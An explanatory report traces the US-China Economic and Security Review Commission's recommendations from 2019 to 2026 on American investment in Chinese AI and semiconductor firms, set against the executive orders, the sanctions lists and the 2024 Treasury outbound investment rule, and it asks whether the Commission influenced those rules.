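# The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendations on American investment in Chinese AI and chip firms

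## What is the Commission, and why did it object to American money in Chinese technology firms?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan panel that advises the United States Congress on how trade and investment with China affect American national security. Congress created it in October 2000. Since 2019 its annual reports have included proposals to disclose, screen or bar American investment in Chinese companies, including some that serve China's military. Few of those proposals name artificial intelligence or semiconductors, but they matter to both industries because Chinese AI and chip firms raise money from foreigners and some also work for the army or the police.

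### What the Commission can do

The Commission's *Charter*, the statute that created it, provides for twelve members. The Speaker of the House and the House minority leader choose three each. The Senate's majority and minority leaders recommend three each, and the President pro tempore appoints those six. Members serve terms of about two years and have one vote each. Most of the 2026 members listed in *Commission Members* are former congressional staff or officials. The chair, Randall Schriver, was an assistant secretary of defense, and the vice chair, Michael Kuiken, spent nearly 23 years in the Senate.

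Members hold hearings, take testimony and may ask federal agencies, including the CIA, for information. Congress requires them to report by 1 December each year, in a public and a classified version, and prescribes the subjects, which include American investment in China. The financing of Chinese technology firms therefore falls within the Commission's mandate. The Commission has no power to act on its conclusions, such as by writing a regulation, stopping a transaction or putting a company on a sanctions list. Its recommendations go to Congress and the president, who do not have to follow them.

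The Commission held eight public hearings for its *2019 Report to Congress*, heard 77 expert witnesses, travelled to Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China, and agreed on 38 recommendations. All twelve members voted for the report, which is a sign of agreement between the parties, though it does not show that every member would have backed each item on its own.

### Why a civilian firm can be a military problem

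One of the 2019 hearings dealt with military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, capital and talent between civilian firms and the armed forces. The report that followed devoted a section to the policy, covering artificial intelligence, new materials and new energy. In these fields, civilian laboratories may well be ahead of military ones, and the same product can serve both civilian and military customers. Shopping centres and security services, for example, can use the same facial recognition software.

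Two years later, the Commission's *U.S.-China Financial Connectivity and Risks to U.S. National Security* (2021), a chapter of that year's annual report, examined how China's defence industry was financed. Two decades earlier, nearly all the money had come from state banks and subsidies, and it had gone to state-owned conglomerates. By 2021 the industry also raised money through venture capital, share issues and bonds, and more of the money was reaching private firms with dual-use products. Local governments offered incentives too. Hebei Province, for instance, gave firms with dual-use research projects priority for military-civil fusion funding.

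Hikvision shows how state and foreign ownership can mix. A research institute belonging to CETC, a state-owned defence conglomerate, founded the company in 2001, and by 2016 it was the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment. CETC still held 40.8 percent of the shares in mid-2021. Foreign investors raised their stake from 4 percent to 12 percent in about a year, once they could buy the stock through Hong Kong. SenseTime, a computer vision company, also had both state and foreign backers. The venture arm of the American chip designer Qualcomm joined its $620 million funding round in May 2018, and SenseTime also took money from a fund whose partners include China's internet regulator and its finance ministry.

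How well the policy works is another matter. The Commission acknowledged that secrecy keeps most civilian firms out of defence procurement, and that those who do get in often supply materials and parts but may not build complete systems. Drawing on work by the scholar Yoram Evron, it placed the policy's main effects in traditional weapons research, logistics and public security, and not in major warfighting capabilities. (Public security is, however, where face-recognition firms find much of their business.)

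Speakers at the Commission's *Hearing on U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021) also differed over how firmly Beijing controls companies. Opening the hearing on 19 March, Commissioner Bob Borochoff described a system in which the Communist Party "always has the upper hand". Tamar Groswald Ozery, a legal scholar at Harvard, then testified that people commonly portray state ownership as an easy means of control, but that the reality is "far from simple". She said that powerful firms and officials have their own interests, and that the party-state can mobilise companies only by making political and economic sacrifices. The Commission eventually said it was not clear whether Beijing was actively diverting foreign capital to national objectives. Its case therefore rests on exposure to a risk, and it did not trace American dollars into particular weapons.

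### How American money reaches these firms

In a direct investment, an American company sets up or buys a business in China and helps to run it. Venture capital funds instead buy stakes in young private companies, usually over several rounds. They helped to finance nearly all of China's first internet giants, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Most foreign venture money in China has gone to consumer businesses, but speech recognition and computer vision, both branches of AI, are exceptions. The disclosure rules for listed shares don't cover private deals, so researchers depend on commercial databases, which include only what investors choose to report.

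Portfolio investment gives the investor no control. An American can buy a Chinese company's shares in New York, in Hong Kong or on the mainland exchanges in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Beijing opened the mainland exchanges to approved foreign institutions in 2002. Since 2014, anyone with a Hong Kong account has been able to invest there through a link called Stock Connect. Beijing caps total foreign ownership of any listed company at 30 percent. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, trades in both Hong Kong and Shanghai.

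Many Americans own such shares without having picked them. An index fund copies a published list of securities, so when the firm that compiles the list adds a Chinese company, every fund that follows the list must buy the company's shares. Johannes Petry, a political economist who testified in March 2021, called the effect "quasi-automatic asset reallocations". MSCI, a leading index provider, began adding mainland shares to its emerging-markets indices in 2018. By September 2021, Chinese shares made up 34 percent of its main emerging-markets index.

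Chinese companies listed in New York often use a structure called a variable interest entity, or VIE, to get around Chinese laws that restrict foreign ownership in several industries, including the internet. The founders register a holding company offshore, often in the Cayman Islands, and list it in New York. Its subsidiary signs contracts with the Chinese business that entitle the holding company to the business's profits. American shareholders own part of the holding company, but neither they nor the holding company owns the Chinese business.

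The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capital Markets and China* (2021) describes two cases that show how this can hurt investors. In 2010, when Yahoo held 43 percent of Alibaba, Alibaba cut Yahoo out of its payments firm, Alipay, by moving the firm into a separate VIE under Alibaba's chairman, Jack Ma. After Beijing suspended the share sale of Alipay's successor, Ant, global investors reportedly had an estimated $10 billion in an offshore shell, with no legal rights and no other way to get their money out. The Commission called the VIE structure illegal under Chinese law, although Chinese regulators had long tolerated it.

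### The case for restriction

The Commission concluded, partly from testimony at its March hearing, that inclusion in indices had lowered Chinese companies' cost of capital. It reasoned that when an American buys an existing share, the money goes to the seller, but the demand raises the share price, so the company can raise more from each new share it issues. The Commission did not estimate the size of the effect. It also admitted that other investors could replace the Americans, as happened in January 2021, when Europeans and Asians bought discounted shares in SMIC and other companies that Americans had to sell.

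The Commission's second claim, that American investors bring knowledge as well as money, was better supported. Adam Lysenko of Strider Technologies, a commercial intelligence firm, testified that foreign private equity investors often lend their own technical experts to the Chinese companies they back, which speeds up product development. They also bring management skill and business contacts. Chinese technology firms can usually raise money at home, from the state if necessary, so the Commission reasoned that this help might be worth more to them than the investment itself. This reasoning applies to venture capital and private equity but not to index funds, which don't offer companies advice.

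Export controls do not close either channel. They cover goods, software and technical information, so a firm that cannot buy American equipment may still sell shares to American pension funds. The Commission gave the example of Anhui Sun-Create, a radar manufacturer. The Commerce Department restricted exports to the company in August 2018 because it was acquiring technology for military use, but Americans could still lawfully buy its stock three years later.

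The last objection concerns the risks to ordinary savers. Index providers choose securities by value and liquidity without considering national security, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, does not supervise how they do it. In September 2021 MSCI's China index still contained iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and Dahua, a camera maker, almost two years after the Commerce Department had restricted exports to both over surveillance in Xinjiang. Someone could own both through a retirement fund without knowing it. Poor accounts and the VIE's weak legal claims add to the risks savers bear, which nobody has clearly described. This argument is about investor protection and would hold even if no Chinese company had ever sold anything to the army. The Commission combined it with the security argument, which helps to explain why its proposals range from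 warning labels to outright bans.

### The restrictions already in force

By the time the Commission published this case in November 2021, two presidents had already acted on part of it. *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Communist Chinese Military Companies* (Trump, 2020), an executive order of 12 November 2020, declared a national emergency over China's use of American capital to modernise its forces. From 11 January 2021, it barred Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of 31 companies that the Defense Department had labelled Communist Chinese military companies, or funds and derivatives based on those securities. Most of the companies were in fields such as aerospace, shipbuilding, nuclear power and telecoms, but the list also included Huawei, Hikvision, the cloud-computing firm Inspur and the computer maker Dawning. The Defense Department soon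 raised the number to 44.

The order caused much confusion. The New York Stock Exchange said that it would delist three Chinese telecoms companies, reversed the decision four days later, and then delisted them after all. Teresa Kong, a portfolio manager at the fund company Matthews Asia, told the March hearing that some brokers had stopped trading altogether while they waited for guidance, leaving investors with paper losses. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, made the opposite complaint, that the government needed so much evidence to list a company that it could not keep up with the threat. But in March and May 2021 a federal court in Washington suspended the government's listings of the smartphone maker Xiaomi and the data firm Luokung because the Defense Department had not shown sufficient ties to China's military.

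In *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies*, Biden (2021) kept the ban but moved the choice of companies from the Defense Department to the Treasury. Under the new test in the order, issued on 3 June 2021, a company qualified if it worked in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, or if it owned or belonged to a company that did. OFAC (2021), the Treasury's sanctions office, initially named 59 companies on a new Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC List), and the ban took effect on 2 August. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2021) noted that the ban covers securities traded anywhere in the world.

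Two other government lists overlap with this one, and people often confuse the three.

| List | Who keeps it | What it means for a company on it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Exporters need a licence to supply it; Americans may still buy its shares | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law |
| 1260H list | Defense Department | An official label as a Chinese military company, with no ban on buying its shares | Section 1260H of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021 |
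| NS-CMIC List | Treasury Department | Americans may not buy its publicly traded securities | Presidential emergency powers, which lapse unless the president renews them |

Three departments each apply their own test, so their lists do not match. In 2021 Inspur was on the NS-CMIC List but faced no export controls. Wuhan Guide Infrared, which makes night-vision systems, was on no American list, although a Chinese fund devoted to military companies held its shares.

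When the Commission reported, the main AI and chip companies on the NS-CMIC List were Huawei, Hikvision, Inspur, SMIC and Changsha Jingjia Microelectronics. The best-known AI start-ups were added a month later. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021), the Treasury added SenseTime on 10 December and eight more companies on 16 December, including the face-recognition firms Megvii and CloudWalk, and Dawning, which had come off the list in June. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021) put Megvii in the surveillance technology sector. The South China Morning Post reported that SenseTime had to postpone an imminent share sale in Hong Kong. Its earlier American backers had bought private stakes, which neither president's order covered.

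## What did the annual reports recommend, year by year?

Between 2019 and 2024, the Commission first proposed rules to protect Americans investing in China, then bans on buying shares in named companies, and later bans on investing in whole technologies. In 2023, however, it asked only for more information, and none of its public recommendations in 2025 dealt with outbound investment.

The Commission's *Recommendations*, an online collection, gives the wording of the proposals. The Commission marks ten recommendations in each report as key ones, and most of its proposals concern other subjects, such as Taiwan, medicines and undersea cables. It sometimes asks Congress to "enact" a law and sometimes only to "consider" one. The proposals on outbound investment are easy to confuse with those on Chinese investment in American companies, which a government committee called CFIUS reviews. The Commission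 also wanted stricter rules for Chinese investment, in 2023 and 2025 for example, but those rules would not have stopped an American from buying anything in China.

### 2019 and 2020: listings and disclosure

In its first key recommendation of 2019, the Commission asked Congress to stop some Chinese companies from issuing securities on American stock exchanges. It gave four grounds:

- The company's auditors do not give the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors for the American authorities, timely access to their papers on its Chinese operations.
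- The company's disclosure procedures fall short of best practice on American and European exchanges.
- The company uses a VIE.
- The company does not comply with Regulation Fair Disclosure, which requires companies to release important information to all investors at the same time.

The recommendation reads most naturally as requiring only one ground, though the Commission did not say so. On that reading, the third ground alone would have barred many Chinese internet companies from New York's stock exchanges, however good their accounts were.

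All four grounds concern what investors can find out or legally claim. None concerns the military, so the ban would not have applied to a maker of missile parts with clean accounts and ordinary shares. The ban would also have covered only American exchanges, so it would not have affected Hikvision, for example, which lists its shares in Shenzhen.

The third key recommendation would have required every company selling shares to the American public to disclose any financial support from the Chinese government, including grants, cheap loans, tax concessions and government purchasing. Companies would also have had to disclose the conditions attached to that support and any ties the company had to the Communist Party. In a lesser recommendation, the Commission asked for a report on how much Chinese debt Americans held. All this information would again have been for investors deciding whether to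 buy.

The first recommendation in the Commission's 2020 report was that Congress make reciprocity the basis of all legislation on China, including in investment and financial market transactions. The Commission also asked for better data on China's financial system and American exposure to it, and for the government to extend sanctions on a Chinese company to its parent. Under that rule, a sanction on Hikvision would probably have reached CETC, the defence conglomerate behind it. Neither of these proposals was a ban on investment, although Trump had signed one only weeks before.

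### 2021: VIEs, lists and screening

The Commission made its fullest set of proposals in November 2021, when five of its ten key recommendations dealt with American money in China. It put variable interest entities (VIEs) first, asking Congress to consider "prospectively prohibiting" American investment in VIEs linked to Chinese companies. The word "prospectively" suggests that people who already owned the shares could have kept them. In 2019 the Commission had instead wanted to stop such companies from selling securities in New York.

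The Commission also proposed a fallback in case Congress did not want a ban. Exchanges would mark VIEs in their stock symbols, and brokers would have to warn customers that they might have no legal recourse. Investors would also lose favourable federal tax treatment on gains and losses from later purchases. Unlike a ban, these measures would let investors keep buying if they accepted the risk and the tax treatment.

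The same recommendation covered index providers. Any provider whose indices included shares from the mainland or Hong Kong exchanges, or Chinese VIEs listed in the United States, would have come under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That includes MSCI. But the Commission did not specify what the SEC should then require, and supervision alone would not have taken iFlytek or Dahua out of an index. The Commission also wanted listed companies to report their transactions with companies on the Entity List or the NS-CMIC List. (It attached this to guidance that the SEC was considering on environmental and social reporting, next to a proposal on forced labour in Xinjiang.)

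In Recommendation 5, the Commission asked Congress to widen the ban on the securities of companies on the NS-CMIC List. Biden's order still allowed American banks and brokers to handle trades in these securities for foreign clients. The proposed law would have barred them from carrying out, supporting or servicing trades in them in any market and for any customer. Foreign investors could still have bought the shares, but only through a foreign intermediary.

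The Commission also wanted a longer list, and asked for more resources to identify companies that support China's military-industrial complex, along with their subsidiaries. It suggested that American officials start with companies that Chinese securities issuers and exchanges already label as military to attract local investors. Officials might have found Wuhan Guide Infrared, the night-vision firm, this way.

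Recommendation 8 would probably have changed more. The Commission asked Congress to consider a law under which a Chinese company sanctioned by one American authority would automatically be sanctioned by the others, unless the president or the authority that acted first granted a waiver. Companies on the Entity List would have been added to the NS-CMIC List, and vice versa. Americans could no longer have bought shares in iFlytek or Dahua, and exporters would have needed licences to supply Inspur.

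Adding companies to the NS-CMIC List automatically would have been a problem because the lists have different purposes. The Commerce Department may restrict exports to a company for reselling American parts to Iran, even if the company does no work for China's army or police. A company listed automatically might have sued, as Xiaomi and Luokung had done over their own listings, unless Congress wrote the new law to bar such challenges.

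Recommendation 9 would have required the Treasury to produce an accurate annual account of American portfolio investment in China since 2008, including money that went through offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands. The account would have broken down the total by Chinese sector, type of American institution and sanctioned company. It would also have listed the largest Chinese recipients, with a suggested threshold of $100 million, and the largest American investors, for example those with more than 2 percent of the total. Congress could then have seen how much American money was in chipmakers, for example, before deciding whether to ban such investment, but the Commission recommended the bans at the same time as it asked for the figures.

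In recommendation 4, the Commission asked Congress to consider giving the government power to screen American companies' moves of critical production to China. This "would include screening related outbound investment by U.S. entities". The secretaries of defense and commerce and the US Trade Representative would have worked out the procedures, and the president could have prohibited a supply relationship or a transaction. The Commission was worried about losing factories and skills at home. The scheme would probably not have covered a venture fund buying a stake in a Beijing software company, because that moves no American factory.

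One lesser recommendation went further than any of these. The Commission wanted Congress to define categories of Chinese people and companies that should face full blocking sanctions for harming vital American interests or grossly abusing human rights. Such sanctions freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from nearly all dealings with it, so they would also have stopped private investment, which the NS-CMIC ban did not.

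### 2022 and 2023: theft, war and disclosure

In 2022 the Commission asked Congress to have the Treasury require American corporations, and the American subsidiaries of foreign corporations, to disclose each year all their holdings in firms linked to China's military. The definition of such firms included any with a production permit, qualification or certificate from the People's Liberation Army or from the state agency that oversees the defence industry. The Commission did not repeat its 2021 proposals on VIEs or index providers that year.

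Under this test, a company would have had to check its own Chinese holdings for military permits instead of relying on a government list. This could have revealed firms that no American department had noticed. But the duty fell on "corporations", and most venture capital funds are partnerships, so the proposal, read literally, might not have covered the investors who bring the most expertise to young AI firms.

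Two lesser recommendations in 2022 included investment bans, both in response to theft. The first would have required the US Trade Representative to keep a list of Chinese firms in critical sectors that had benefited from stolen or forcibly transferred intellectual property. The Treasury could then have banned investment in them, and the Commerce Department could have refused export licences, for a rolling period of five years. The second would have had the Treasury use the president's existing powers to prohibit investment in Chinese entities involved in state-sponsored hacking of Americans. A chip designer that had copied American technology could have come under the first ban even if it had no military customers.

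The Commission also proposed that any entity under American national security restrictions, including everyone on the Entity List, should lose access to the main American payment systems. It presented this as a trade measure, but the proposal would have made it very hard for such a company to receive dollars from anyone, including investors.

The last of the 2022 proposals on investment was that Congress should let the president make American companies sell their operations, assets and investments in China if China used, or imminently threatened, military force against the United States or one of its allies and partners. The president could have named particular companies or whole sectors. Unlike the VIE ban of 2021, this would have covered investments that Americans already held. It's also the only proposal of the period that would have had no effect in peacetime, except perhaps on investors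 who feared that a president might one day use the power.

In 2023 the Commission returned to disclosure. Its first key recommendation was for Congress to consider a framework under which listed companies would tell investors how exposed they were to China. The suggested disclosures were the share of their assets in China, joint ventures with Chinese firms, research done in the country, and the influence of Communist Party personnel on their decisions. A lesser recommendation was for the Federal Reserve and other financial authorities to ask banks and investment institutions about their involvement in China, including any Chinese investment products they sold to Americans.

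A third proposal that year was a public database of links between Chinese companies, investment firms, universities and research institutes and the army, the intelligence agencies and the Party's influence network. American companies could have consulted it before choosing a partner. It might have helped careful investors more than the other two proposals, but none of the three would have stopped an investor who had read the information from investing anyway.

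Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in August 2023. The recommendations in the Commission's annual report that November did not mention it.

### 2024: from companies to sectors

In its seventh key recommendation of 2024, the Commission asked Congress to direct the administration to create an Outbound Investment Office with its own staff and budget. The office would use "a sector-based approach" to prohibit American investment in technologies that the government had identified as a threat to national or economic security.

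Under a list-based ban, officials have to find a company, gather evidence and defend their decision to list it, and Americans may invest in the company until it is listed. A sector-based ban covers any company that does a certain kind of work, so it can apply to a start-up that no official has heard of. But it also covers firms with no military connection, and investors have to work out for themselves whether a company falls within the sector.

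The office would have added sectors over time to match the investment ban to export controls. If American companies could not sell a technology to China, Americans could not finance a Chinese company's attempt to develop it. This nearly answers the earlier complaint that Americans could still buy shares in Anhui Sun-Create, although in 2021 the Commission had wanted to match lists of companies rather than technologies.

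Americans would have had to notify the office of their investments in sectors where investment remained legal. The Commission wanted the notifications to cover passive flows as well as direct investment, so that officials would have evidence when debating whether to extend the bans to portfolio investment. It did not recommend that extension, so an index fund could have kept holding Chinese chip shares as long as the holdings were reported.

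The Commission's third key recommendation was that Congress consider ending federal tax benefits for new investments in Chinese companies on the Entity List, the NS-CMIC List or the 1260H list, to make their shares less attractive. Investors would have lost the lower tax rate on capital gains and the right to deduct losses from gains in later years. Fund managers would have lost the favourable tax treatment of carried interest, their share of a fund's profits.

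For companies already under the NS-CMIC ban, the tax change would have mattered mainly for private stakes. It would have had more effect on companies only on the other two lists. But pension funds and university endowments would have had little reason to sell, because they mostly pay no tax on capital gains.

The Commission also made two lesser proposals. It recommended that the Commerce Department and the Treasury publish more detailed figures on American investment in China, by sector and by the true nationality of the company that received the money. It had wanted similar figures from the Treasury in 2021. It also proposed a plan for the quantum industry that would, among other things, coordinate policy on outbound investment so that it did not advance Chinese capabilities. Quantum was the only technology that the Commission named in a proposal on outbound investment in 2024. The first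 key recommendation that year was solely about AI, but it was for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence in the United States.

### 2025 and 2026: chips without investors

AI and chips became prominent in November 2025, in proposals about exports. The Commission wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in advanced chips, and to let Chinese customers rent the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them. It also proposed a single agency for export controls and sanctions, which would have included the Treasury's OFAC. In a lesser recommendation on robots and other autonomous systems, which it called the physical embodiment of AI, the Commission asked for sanctions on Chinese robotics firms that support the army. It did not specify whether those sanctions should include a ban on investment.

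No public recommendation that year dealt specifically with outbound investment. One of the ten key recommendations is classified, but it concerns US-China competition in advanced technology, so it may address the subject.

In the opening letter of the *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, the commissioners wrote that they had reached "a broad and bipartisan consensus", the same phrase they had used in 2019. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the 2025 vote was unanimous, as the 2019 vote had been.

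The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has two relevant chapters. They are "Silicon to Sovereignty", on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology from the chip to the finished model, and "Hong Kong: Enabler of China's Global Finance and Technology Ambitions". The report makes 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language news summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The Commission wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that their sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity, memory or packaging that American customers needed. It also wanted independent security reviews before anyone used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings.

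In its Hong Kong chapter, the Commission described the city as an increasingly important place for mainland technology companies to raise international capital. Radio Free Asia reported that mainland-controlled companies accounted for 96 percent of the initial public offerings there, by number, in the first half of 2026. The Commission had the same concern about foreign money in 2021, but American listing rules do not apply in Hong Kong. The summary, which covers only some of the 30 recommendations, mentions no new proposal to restrict American investment, possibly in part because Congress had already put outbound controls into law.

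| Year | Tool | Target | AI or chips named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Listing ban, disclosure | Chinese companies that withhold audit papers or use VIEs; state support and Party ties | No |
| 2020 | Data, wider sanctions | Exposure to China's financial system; parents of sanctioned companies | No |
| 2021 | Securities bans, disclosure, tax, screening | VIEs; companies on the NS-CMIC List and Entity List; production moved to China | No |
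| 2022 | Disclosure, investment bans, forced divestment | Military-linked firms; firms that gained from theft or hacking; any American assets in China during a military crisis | No |
| 2023 | Disclosure | American companies and banks with exposure to China | No |
| 2024 | Sector-based bans, notification, tax | Technologies that the government considers a threat; companies on any of three lists | No, but quantum is |
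| 2025 | No public proposal on outbound investment | None | Yes, mainly in export controls |
| 2026 | None in Radio Free Asia's summary | None | Yes, in export controls and rules on Chinese AI models |

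## How do the 2023–24 outbound investment rules work, and did the Commission shape them?

Executive Order 14105, which Biden signed on 9 August 2023, restricts private deals in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI but leaves almost all stock market investment unrestricted. In it, he declared a national emergency over attempts by "countries of concern" to develop technology for their armed forces, intelligence services and police. He named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern. He told the Treasury to ban some American investments and require notice of others.

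The Treasury took 15 months to write the detailed regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which took effect on 2 January 2025. Like the Commission, the Treasury was concerned about the management help and contacts that American investors bring, so it focused on deals likely to provide these as well as money.

### Who and what the 2024 rule covers

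The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making a banned investment. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American, but colleagues may go ahead with it if the executive takes no part in the decision, the documents or the negotiations.

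A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, if its main place of business is there, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. A company headquartered in Beijing therefore can't escape the rule by registering in the Cayman Islands. The rule also covers a holding company that gets more than half of its revenue or profit from Chinese firms doing restricted work, even if it controls them only by contract. Variable interest entity (VIE) structures generally fit this description, but the rule treats them no more harshly than other structures.

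Covered transactions include share purchases, convertible debt, joint ventures, new factories or laboratories in China, and stakes in foreign funds likely to invest in the three sectors there. An ordinary bank loan doesn't count unless it gives the lender something like a board seat or a share of the profits.

The rules prohibit some covered transactions and make others notifiable, which means Americans may make the investment but must tell the Treasury within 30 days of completing it. Investors have to work out for themselves which class a deal belongs to, because officials do not approve deals one by one the way CFIUS does for foreign investment in the United States.

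For chips, the answer depends on how advanced the company's work is. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that does any of the following:

- develops software for designing chips, or makes equipment for producing them in volume
- designs chips at or above the performance level at which American export controls apply to advanced processors
- makes logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, NAND memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below
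- uses advanced packaging, which stacks or closely connects several chips
- builds or sells supercomputers above a set speed

Investment in a company that designs, makes or packages any other chip, however simple, is notifiable. The rules have no notifiable class for quantum technology. Americans may not invest in any company that develops quantum computers, and the bans on investment in quantum sensors and networks depend partly on what the technology is used for.

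The AI tests are based on what a system is for and how much computation went into training it, counted in arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications.

| | Test by use | Test by training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Designed exclusively, or intended by the developer, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences |
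| Notifiable | Designed for any of those uses but not caught by the ban, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | More than 10^23 operations |

An AI system has to meet only one test for the rule to cover an investment in its developer. A general chatbot trained with 10^24 operations would make the investment notifiable, and one trained with 2 × 10^25 would make it prohibited, even if the military never used the chatbot. A chatbot trained with fewer than 10^23 operations and with none of the listed uses falls outside the rule. The use tests are harder to apply because they can depend on what the developer intends, which an outsider learns mainly by asking. Face recognition software, for example, may suit both shops and police forces, and the developer's intent can determine whether an investment is legal.

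Under the rule, developing an AI system includes substantially modifying someone else's. A start-up that reworks a large open model for sale can therefore be covered, but a company that only tunes one for its own office use generally is not.

The rule also prohibits an otherwise notifiable investment if the Chinese company is on the Entity List, the NS-CMIC List or one of several other government lists. This partly closed the gap that the earlier securities orders had left for private stakes. But being listed triggers the prohibition only if the company is also doing work that the rule covers.

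### Knowledge, penalties and exceptions

An investor is liable only if it knew the relevant facts, but the Treasury's definition of knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable and anything the investor would have learned from "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". Officials will consider what questions the investor asked and whether it sought contractual assurances, checked public sources and commercial databases, or ignored evasive answers. A fund that discovers after the deal that the company it invested in had trained a model above the threshold has 30 days to report it.

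The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake. In July 2026 it fined an American company $200,000 for failing to report a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics firm, according to AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026). The fine could exceed twice the sum invested because the fixed maximum applies to small deals.

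The largest exception is for publicly traded securities, on any exchange and in any currency. Americans may also buy units in investment companies registered with the SEC, such as index funds and mutual funds. They may commit up to $2 million to a private fund as a limited partner, or more if the fund promises in a contract not to use their money for restricted deals. These exceptions do not apply if the investment gives the American more than the usual protections of a minority shareholder. McDermott's *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* explains that, under a later Treasury clarification, a bank underwriting a further offering by a listed company may acquire new shares if they are interchangeable with those already trading.

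### One company, three ways to invest

Suppose a Beijing company has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations and isn't on any American list. An American venture fund buys 5 percent of the company privately. The company then lists in Hong Kong, and the venture fund buys more shares on the exchange. Finally, the venture fund buys units in an American index fund that holds the company's shares.

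| What the fund buys | 2024 Treasury rule | Commission's 2021 proposals | Commission's 2024 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private stake | Prohibited | Legal, unless the company uses a VIE | Prohibited, if the government has identified this kind of AI as a threat |
| Shares on the exchange | Legal, with no notification | Legal, unless the company uses a VIE | Legal, but the fund must notify the government |
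| Units in an index fund | Legal, with no notification | Legal in most cases, with the index provider under SEC supervision | Legal, but the government must be told of the holding |

The Hong Kong listing would not make the first purchase legal, and the Treasury could still force the fund to sell its original 5 percent. The second purchase would no longer be exempt if it gave the fund a board seat.

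Suppose that the Commerce Department had put the company on the Entity List. The results under the 2024 rule would be the same. Under the Commission's 2021 proposals, the company would have gone onto the NS-CMIC List automatically, and Americans could not have bought its shares directly or through a fund. The private stake would still have been legal unless it involved a VIE or the company was under full blocking sanctions. In 2021, the Commission was therefore strictest about the kind of investment that the Treasury later exempted. Its 2024 proposals were closer to the rule, but would also have removed tax benefits on new investments in the company.

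### Did the Commission shape the rules?

Congress had considered regulating outbound investment well before the Commission proposed screening in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) traces the idea to 2016. Drafts of the 2018 law that strengthened CFIUS contained outbound provisions, but negotiators weakened or dropped them after pressure from business, and Congress reformed export controls instead.

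The National Critical Capabilities Defense Act is the best candidate for the Commission's influence, but it predates the Commission's recommendation of November 2021. Bob Casey, John Cornyn and four other senators introduced the bill on 26 May 2021, almost six months earlier, so the recommendation cannot have inspired it (U.S. Senate, *To require reviews of United States investment in foreign countries*, 2021). The two had much the same purpose. Under the bill, a committee led by the Office of the US Trade Representative would have reviewed American companies' transactions in countries of concern when critical capabilities were at stake (Rhodium Group, 2022). The recommendation also gave the Trade Representative a role. If either borrowed from the other, the Commission more likely borrowed from the bill.

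The House version came a month after the Commission's report, but Fortnam (2021) reported in *House lawmakers intro companion outbound investment review bill* that it was identical to the Senate's. The Commission may have encouraged the House sponsors to act, but it did not change their text.

The senators' stated reasons also leave it unclear whether the Commission influenced their bill. The announcement of a Hudson Institute (2021) event with Casey and Cornyn described the bill as a response to the loss of technology and production capacity to China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in September 2022, Cornyn warned of forced technology transfers, according to the biotechnology trade group BIO. The Commission shared both concerns, but so did much of Washington. Congress Docket's *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021* (2021) records no action on the Senate bill after that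 hearing.

Casey and Cornyn then proposed a weaker amendment, which would have required investors to notify the Treasury of certain deals without prohibiting any. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill in July 2023, but Congress left it out of the final law. Biden signed his order about two weeks after the Senate vote. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the order followed several failed attempts at legislation.

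Some evidence suggests that people working on the policy read the Commission's work. *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), an Atlantic Council design for outbound controls, cites the Commission's 2021 chapter on financial ties in a footnote, beside a statement by the bill's sponsors. Some experts also testified to both the Commission and Congress. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, testified to the Commission in April 2023, four months before the order. *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (Kilcrease, 2023) offered proposals on both inbound and outbound investment. Later testimony published by CNAS (2024) drew on earlier appearances before the Commission, the Senate Banking Committee and a House subcommittee. If the Commission and Congress heard the same advice from the same person, one would expect similar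 proposals from them even if neither followed the other.

The Treasury doesn't mention the Commission in the background to its 2024 rule, which discusses Biden's order, 60 comment letters on the first outline and more than 40 on the full proposal. The Congressional Research Service doesn't mention it either in its account of how outbound regulation developed. The Wall Street Journal article *U.S. Should Restrict Investment in China Due to Security Concerns, Panel Says* (O'Keeffe, 2021) called the Commission "influential", but this is evidence of its reputation rather than its effect on any particular rule.

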